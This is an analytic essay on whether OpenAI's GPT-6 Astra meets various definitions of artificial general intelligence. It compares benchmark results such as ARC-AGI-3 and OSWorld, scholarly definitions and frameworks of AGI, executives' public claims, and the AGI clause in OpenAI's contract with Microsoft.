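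The *Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, used 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed, taking about 29 hours on average. The best AI system produced work that a client would accept on only 2.5% of them. The two studies appeared about a month apart, so AI progress between them can't explain the difference in results. The freelance projects were longer, and many involved video, 3D models or architectural drawings. Both results are now about a year old and are weak evidence of how Astra would score. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches, OpenAI left its own test of economic work out of Astra's launch materials.

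OpenAI did publish other results for Astra, which Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* compares with the charter's definition. Astra completed 72.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 65.7% and took 75 minutes. Astra scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a full multi-step workflow.

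These figures are impressive for a machine that works without supervision, but they don't show that it can hold a job. If each task in a day's work had a 72.6% chance of success and failures were independent, Astra would complete five in a row only about 20% of the time. The scores also don't measure how well an ordinary employee would do on the same tasks, a comparison that Müller and Bostrom's criterion requires.

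Much of the praise for Astra concerns assisted work. The head of applied research at Harvey, which develops AI for lawyers, said that Astra approaches legal work as a discerning lawyer would and notices unsupported assumptions. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* quotes the remark from OpenAI's announcement, so the remark is a customer's recommendation rather than a test result. Even if it is accurate, a lawyer who gives Astra the right documents and checks its draft is doing part of the job. The machine could get credit for the paralegal's part of that work under Nilsson's test, but it would get none under Grace and colleagues' definition, which requires machines to be unaided.

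A Chinese commentary on Astra, Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI system managed by itself. The system fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. The account is second-hand and covers only one shop, and many human owners also lose money in their first months. Still, a shop manager has to notice when a series of individually reasonable decisions is leading to trouble, which a test of separate office tasks wouldn't measure.

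Grace and colleagues' standard is the easiest to judge because a single task that people do better is enough to fail it. Machines don't yet repair roofs better than roofers do, let alone more cheaply, so they fail it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he expects Astra to fail even at mental tasks that an eight-year-old can do (*OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026).

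The definition in OpenAI's charter is harder to apply. Business Standard considers Astra closer to being "highly autonomous" than any earlier OpenAI model, which seems right. But "most economically valuable work" has no agreed measure. Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. If so, a government that raised nurses' pay could change how close a machine is to meeting the definition, even if the machine's abilities stayed the same.

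### A stranger's kitchen

Robots have done parts of the coffee test separately. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence showed robots tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in their training data. Later that year, one of its robots made espresso drinks for most of a day on a professional machine, after practising on the equipment. The coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar home and also deal with the householder.

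Demonstrations of household robots can also involve hidden human help. When the company 1X began taking orders for its NEO robot in October 2025, it planned to have remote operators guide the robot through chores it didn't know. Adams and colleagues' version of the test forbids physical help, and moving the robot's arms remotely surely counts as that.

### Three versions of ARC

Chollet's puzzles lasted longest in their original form. The table gives some of the leading scores on each version.

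| Version | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, 2019 | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) and 5% (GPT-4o, 2024) | 75.7% (a preview of OpenAI's o3, December 2024), or 87.5% with far more computing |
| ARC-AGI-2, March 2025 | Single digits (the reasoning models of early 2025) | 84.6% (Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5, July 2026) and 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

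AI systems took five years to beat the first version of ARC-AGI, less than one to beat the second and about six months to beat the third. ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. A player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

Astra has two very different scores on these games. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the non-profit organisation that maintains the tests gives 62.7% with its standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter". A harness is the software that passes each state of the game to the model and returns the model's move. The difference lies in what the model keeps between moves:

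1. Before each move, Astra reasons about the game in text that outsiders don't see.
2. Under the standard harness, that reasoning disappears after the move. Astra keeps only the notes that it has chosen to write down.
3. If Astra has worked out what a switch does but hasn't written it down, it has to work it out again.
4. With the provider adapter, Astra's hidden reasoning carries over to the next move. When the record gets too long, OpenAI's software condenses it.

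Business Standard says the standard test removes Astra's memory after every move, which is slightly overstated because the notes remain. These were often very compact. In one game, Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1" to record a sequence of changes to two coloured mechanisms. Gary Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic models of the world, found this vindicating, according to a post of his that gleem quotes in *On Progress Toward AGI* on a physics forum.

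The amount of reasoning affected Astra's score much less when the adapter let it keep that reasoning. ARC Prize tested six settings, from no extra reasoning to the maximum. Scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% under the standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter. The two headline figures come from different settings. At the maximum setting, the adapter raised the score from 62.7% to 98.6%. On games that Astra solved both ways, it was about 3.7 times as fast with the adapter and used about half as many tokens.

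Live Science reports complaints that Astra's record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation, and that rival developers can't use the adapter. These are reasons to prefer the standard score when comparing companies, but weaker reasons to dismiss the higher score, because the adapter didn't give Astra the rules of any game. The adapter also lets Astra keep its train of thought between moves, as human players do, which makes the comparison with humans fairer in this respect. ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

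ARC Prize had also tested about 500 members of the public and, for each level, calculated the median number of actions among those who finished. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay more efficient even after machines could finish the games, and acknowledged that it had been wrong.

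ARC Prize still doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and the games cover a small part of that range. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite goal. When it launched the test, ARC Prize wrote that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard after seeing Astra's result.

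The games also don't test lasting learning. According to Huxiu, Astra discards its invented notation at the end of each task and can't build on it in the next. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the research company Forrester classes Astra as an early form of AGI but accepts that its learning is limited to a single session. Within a game, Astra has come very close to meeting Chollet's demand for learning from little experience, but it hasn't met Voss's demand for knowledge that accumulates.

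### Abilities of several systems

On 10 September 2026, a week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared it with tests researchers had proposed over the years. For the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, the society found evidence only from earlier GPT models. According to Diario TI's summary, the comparison separates direct tests of Astra from results of earlier systems, estimates, and abilities for which the society found no comparable evidence. The society concluded that the published evidence did not yet justify calling Astra an AGI.

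It also warned against crediting one system with what several have done. OpenAI had just announced a proposed proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped put it into a form a computer could check. The proof might show what OpenAI can build, but not that Astra could have found it.

Newer models usually keep the abilities of older ones, so a defender of Astra could reasonably guess that it can do what GPT-4.5 did in 2025. But developers can remove an ability when they change a model. A company might, for example, train a new model never to claim to be human, which would make it unsuitable for the imitation game.

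The definitions differ on whether results from different systems can be combined. Nilsson's employment test allows it, because each job can have a separate program. Drexler's collection of AI services would also pass as a group. Metaculus requires a single system, and so did Goertzel and Pennachin. Under these two definitions, it is not enough that GPT-4 passed a mathematics exam, GPT-5 held a conversation and Astra learned a game.

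It is also unclear what counts as part of a system. GPT-4.5 needed a persona to win most of its Turing test games, although its parameters were the same without one. In another experiment, ARC Prize let Astra write and run its own code, and Astra built separate programs for navigation, combat and the movements of guards in a maze game. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together. Metaculus requires a system to be able to describe its progress in *Montezuma's Revenge*, which partly answers the question. A model that forgets the game when it ends could do this only from a saved record, so the software that keeps the record would have to count as part of the system.

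## Has the definition of AGI been changed since language models arrived?

Within a week of Astra's release, OpenAI's president and the head of Nvidia had both suggested that AGI was here. Whether they were right may depend on the definition, which each side of the debate accuses the other of changing. Defenders of language models say that sceptics ask for more every time a machine succeeds. Sceptics say that companies and their supporters now accept less than the term originally meant. Others reject both accusations because they think AGI never had an agreed meaning.

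### Have sceptics raised the bar?

People often stop regarding a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it, a tendency researchers call the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler said in about 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Chess is the usual example. Newell and his colleagues had expected a great deal of a successful chess machine, but few people concluded in 1997 that Deep Blue was intelligent.

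Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023) that chatbots such as ChatGPT had achieved the most important parts of AGI. They compared the chatbots to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow and unreliable but could run many kinds of program. They wrote that the models were general in their topics, tasks, kinds of input and output, languages, and ability to take on a new task from a description or a few examples. They gave four reasons why so few people agreed: healthy doubts about the tests, commitment to rival theories, a belief that humans are special, and worry about the economic consequences. Only the first reason concerns the evidence; the other three concern critics' motives, which don't determine whether the critics are right.

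Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also separated objections to how a system is built from objections to what it can do. This distinction is useful in the dispute over lasting learning. A critic who says that an AGI must still know next month what it learned today is asking for an ability, which anyone can test. But Agüera y Arcas and Norvig would reject a demand that the model store this knowledge in its parameters, because that prescribes a mechanism.

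They claimed only competence at almost any information task that people can do, provided someone can pose it in ordinary language and measure the result. They conceded that models that passed law and medical exams were not fully qualified lawyers or doctors. Marcus (2023), in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*, compared their claim to earlier premature ones, such as Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that a summer's work could solve computer vision.

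In February 2026 the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made a stronger case in a comment in *Nature*. They started from a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do". Erika Johnson, who described their argument for the University of California San Diego, reports that they considered evidence at three levels:

- **Turing-test level:** basic literacy and adequate conversation.
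- **Expert level:** gold medals at olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning.
- **Superhuman level:** revolutionary scientific discoveries.

Chen and colleagues think that the best models have reached the expert level, and that critics who demand perfection or revolutionary discoveries expect more of models than of people. They have a point about discoveries, since none of the seven older lists required any, and Anderson and Lebiere explicitly set the standard at everyday human ability.

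Chen and colleagues have a weaker case on learning. They answer the complaint about training data by comparing two equally good chess masters, one who took ten years to reach that level and one who took a single year. They conclude that slower learning need not mean less intelligence. Legg and Hutter's formula supports them, but Chollet, writing before GPT-3, defined intelligence as the efficiency of learning. Remembering a colleague's instruction for a month is also a cognitive task that almost every human can do. Their definition includes the words "almost all", so they could treat this as an exception, but five of the seven older lists required lasting learning.

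Philosophers raised other objections in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the *Nature* article. Daniel Story pointed out that Chen and colleagues defined AGI by human abilities and then dismissed the demand for a body as biased towards humans. Tim Maudlin repeated the objection that Block illustrated with his machine of stored replies, and added that knowing where behaviour comes from is legitimate evidence. A shopper can recognise real fruit at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that people have been making convincing imitations. This is a good reason to examine language models more carefully than people, but it doesn't show that the models lack intelligence. Maudlin also said that they prove an unintelligent system can produce good answers, but this assumes that they are unintelligent, which he needs to show.

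The clearest sign that the bar for AGI has risen is how researchers now treat the Turing test. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) wrote that the test is clearly insufficient because modern language models pass some versions of it. Taken alone, this is the reasoning that Tesler described. But a machine's success can also reveal a flaw in a test, and Block, Hayes and Cohen had criticised this one long before any language model passed it. Researchers have dropped tests after machines passed them, but most of the requirements behind today's complaints predate language models.

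### Has anyone lowered it?

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus answered Chen and colleagues in *Nature* and published a longer version online. They argue that AGI originally meant "robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments and tasks", and that some recent writers weakened the definition by substituting benchmark scores or the ability to do a large share of economically useful work.

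This history is only partly right. Its description fits Goertzel and Pennachin's 2007 definition fairly well, but not Gubrud's 1997 definition, which is based on whether a machine can replace people in industrial and military operations. The economic criterion is therefore as old as the term itself. Nilsson proposed another version of it, his employment test, in 2005.

Defining AGI by money seems to be new. Gubrud and Nilsson asked what work a machine could do, regardless of how much money it made. The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman has since proposed a test in which an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, though he called this ability "artificial capable intelligence" rather than AGI. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly treated AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues object that a narrow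 product such as the iPhone can also generate billions.

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus also claim that robustness and generalisation are central to Legg and Hutter's definition. They are right about generalisation, since the formula adds up an agent's results over a huge range of environments. But it counts only the average reward in each one, so it ignores how reliably the agent earns that reward. An agent that earns the full reward half the time and nothing otherwise gets the same score as an agent that always earns half.

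The "original" standard looks most like one that Marcus himself proposed in 2022, two years after GPT-3. Morris and colleagues quote him as defining AGI as any intelligence that is "flexible and general", with resourcefulness and reliability comparable to or better than a human's. He suggested five tasks to test it: understanding a film, understanding a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, and translating mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Reliability is a sensible requirement, but few of the earliest definitions stated it.

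The reply is stronger on how models reach their answers. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus describe an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources. The models' final ratings often agreed with people's, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings even if the input stated that the evidence was uncertain. This criticism does apply an old standard, because five of the seven older lists required some knowledge of one's own limits.

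Their economic evidence is less convincing. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and they find it hard to reconcile claims of general intelligence with how few firms report meaningful returns. They can use economic effects as evidence without defining AGI by them, but firms can be slow to adopt a capable machine for legal or organisational reasons, and much of this evidence is from 2023 or 2025.

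Many recent definitions of AGI are also easier to meet because they cover only mental work. Earlier, Nilsson's list of jobs had included dishwashers and roofers' helpers, and Grace and colleagues' definition had covered every task. Leaving out physical abilities does have a respectable precedent, since Turing chose typed conversation in 1950 to set them aside.

### Levels instead of a finish line

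Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, reviewed nine earlier definitions and tests and proposed a scale for AGI. Their coauthor Shane Legg had suggested the name AGI and helped write the universal intelligence formula, which had no human benchmark. The new scale measures machines against people, so Legg has changed how he measures general intelligence.

The scale has one axis for breadth, which separates narrow systems from general ones, and another for performance:

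| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | None |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile | None |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | None |
| Superhuman | Better than all humans | None |

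"Skilled adults" means adults who have the skill in question, so an examiner would compare a machine's French only with that of French speakers. This removes an ambiguity in Müller and Bostrom's "typical human", since a typical human can't speak French or perform surgery.

Much of the scheme predates large language models. Morris and colleagues judge what a machine can do and ignore how it does it, as Turing did. They count what a machine could do even if nobody has deployed it, as Nilsson did when he amended his own test. They don't require physical skills, but they treat learning new tasks and knowing when to ask for help as prerequisites for generality. They say less about whether a machine must retain what it learns.

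The scale accommodates several definitions. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's version of AGI at the Emerging level and the OpenAI charter's at the Exceptional level, and they consider Competent AGI the best match for many older definitions. A company can therefore call a chatbot an "Emerging AGI" while its critics correctly say it falls far short of the charter's standard. The scale also lacks an agreed set of tasks. A model that is competent at 60 of 100 tasks and very poor at the other 40 passes if 60 counts as "most", but another examiner could choose tasks on which it fails.

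### Ten abilities and a score of zero

Hendrycks and colleagues did specify the tasks. They defined AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. They took their list of ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists developed this theory by giving people many mental tests and grouping the tests on which scores tended to rise and fall together. Each ability is worth 10 points.

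| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Long-term memory storage means learning new information from recent experience and keeping it. In one sample question, the user asks about the main conflict in a film they showed the system last weekend. In another, the user asks it to format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week. These questions test for the first two disputed shortcomings together, lasting learning and long-term memory. Under memory retrieval, both models earned full points for producing ideas and words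 quickly, but none of the four points for avoiding false statements.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for methods that hide a weakness by relying on a strength. For example, developers put collections of documents into a model's input because the model can't remember them, and add a search engine because its recall is unreliable. They argue that very long inputs are expensive and don't work well for jobs that build on weeks of experience. They suggest that a real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's parameters, which is closer to what Voss wanted.

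Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that when the scores are added up, a model with no long-term memory storage could still reach 90% if it was perfect at everything else, although its amnesia would severely limit it. Multiplying the ten scores instead would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a total of zero, which hides how much GPT-5 had improved. The researchers therefore recommend publishing all ten scores with the total.

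The human comparison is also stricter than it sounds, because a score of 100% requires mastery of all ten abilities, and many well-educated adults would lose points in calculus or musical judgment. The abilities come from studies of people, nearly all of whom can form new memories, so those studies don't show how many points a machine should lose if it can't. The paper acknowledges that weighting the abilities equally is also a choice.

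The framework is a set of task descriptions rather than an automatic test, so anyone may score a newer model, but two graders could reach different totals. Astra would probably gain points for on-the-spot reasoning, because GPT-5 got nothing for working out an unstated rule from feedback, and that is a large part of what Astra does in ARC Prize's games. Astra's memory score would depend on whether the grader gave it credit for notes saved by other software. In 2025 the paper called a score of 100% unlikely within a year, partly because of problems with memory and false statements.

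Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus cite this paper as reaffirming that robustness is essential to AGI. But robustness is not one of the ten abilities, although the paper says examiners should rephrase questions in case a model has seen them before. Marcus is also one of its authors, and its introduction says the criteria for AGI "continually shift" as machines master more tasks. He has therefore helped make both accusations. They are compatible, since different people can change a standard in different directions.

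### Was there ever one standard?

According to Scientific American, the term AGI became popular among computer scientists who were frustrated with the direction of their field. Its early users agreed most clearly in opposing narrow AI, but they disagreed about what should replace it. Voss and Jovanović recall that the aim in 2002 was to build machines that learn, reason and solve problems "similar to the way humans do", but Goertzel and Pennachin rejected human-level intelligence as a standard.

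The required level of performance varied just as much. Nilsson asked for acceptable work, while Grace and colleagues required machines to beat human workers at every task. Both standards are older than GPT-3, so someone who asks for ordinary human or superhuman performance today isn't necessarily lowering or raising the standard.

Earlier definitions agreed more about consciousness. Gubrud explicitly excluded it as a requirement, and Legg and Hutter cared about understanding only if it affected performance. Morris and colleagues list Searle's "strong AI" among earlier definitions of AGI, though he didn't mean it as one. Goertzel and Pennachin came closest to requiring consciousness when they described a program with worries and feelings, but their actual definition requires only some self-understanding. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig therefore have good precedent for leaving consciousness out,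 which they do for the practical reason that nobody knows how to measure it.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) raises a different objection to the idea that there was no standard, pointing out that psychologists already had a definition of general intelligence, the g factor, which AI researchers largely ignored. The g factor is a good starting point for studying whether a model's abilities rise and fall together. But it describes differences between members of a group and doesn't set the score a machine would need to count as generally intelligent.

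The older definitions limited what could count as AGI, even though they shared no threshold. All seven older lists required a system to handle unfamiliar problems, and most required it to keep learning. A definition that omitted both requirements would depart from nearly everything researchers had written about AGI.

### "AGI has arrived"

Earlier in 2026, R&D World reports, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, roughly defined AGI as AI that is still uneven but can do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. He estimated that AI was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. His definition is narrower than the one in OpenAI's charter, which doesn't limit "economically valuable work" to computers.

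At a September briefing about Astra, Brockman told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". According to Information Age, he added that people might later decide that AGI was created around this time, perhaps with this model. He emphasised Astra's ability to fill out forms, use spreadsheets and navigate websites. By OpenAI's own figures, though, Astra failed more than a quarter of the tasks in a computer-use test, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "almost any".

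Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had already told the podcaster Lex Fridman in an interview that AGI existed. His working definition was an AI agent that creates a popular app worth a billion dollars, even if the app soon disappears. An agent could meet that definition once by luck. Huang conceded that 100,000 of these agents would have no chance of building Nvidia, so he was not claiming that they could replace a company's staff.

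Huang gave no definition in September. In the post quoted in the Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, he congratulated OpenAI, said that "AGI has arrived", and mentioned the number of Nvidia chips used to train Astra. Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, adds that he promised 400,000 more in the post. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that ‘AGI has arrived’* suggests that he was trying to sell chips, and notes that he had recently said AGI didn't matter.

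Marcus responded that such a claim needs a clear definition and convincing evidence, according to UNIAN's *Глава Nvidia заявив, що людство увійшло в епоху AGI*. Rebecca Johnson, the evaluation specialist in Sydney, made a similar point about another OpenAI definition, systems "generally smarter than humans". She asked which humans OpenAI meant, at what tasks, and with what tools and memory. She doesn't think the public evidence shows that Astra is AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by.

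Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less enthusiastic than Brockman. On a podcast before the Astra briefing, he called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", though he thought it was "sort of" here or at least close. Toby Walsh agreed that AGI is a marketing term, but told Information Age that it matters to OpenAI because the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

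### The contract that depended on AGI

The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of technology companies, similarly argues that AI firms have made AGI central to their pitch to investors. For several years OpenAI had a more direct financial interest in the definition. Under a 2019 partnership, Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's technology except for AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it.

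An early declaration of AGI could have cut off Microsoft's access to new models, so OpenAI stood to benefit from a loose definition and Microsoft from a strict one. The reported threshold of $100 billion in profit would have protected Microsoft's access for a long time, whatever the models could do. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration.

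Willison (2026), a programmer who traced the AGI clause's history, quotes a joint statement of 27 February 2026 that the contract's definition of AGI and the process for applying it were unchanged. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took those words to mean that the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder reported the same.

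Brockman made his claim about Astra more than four months after that announcement, so a wish to escape Microsoft's terms can't easily explain it. Other commercial motives remain, but they don't all favour a weaker definition. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus associate weaker definitions with growing commercial incentives. But according to Erika Johnson, Chen and colleagues think industry leaders ask too much of AI, because they judge it by profitability and so demand perfect reliability, which nobody expects of an individual human. A law firm deciding whether to replace a paralegal has good reason to demand more than a philosopher deciding whether a machine is intelligent.
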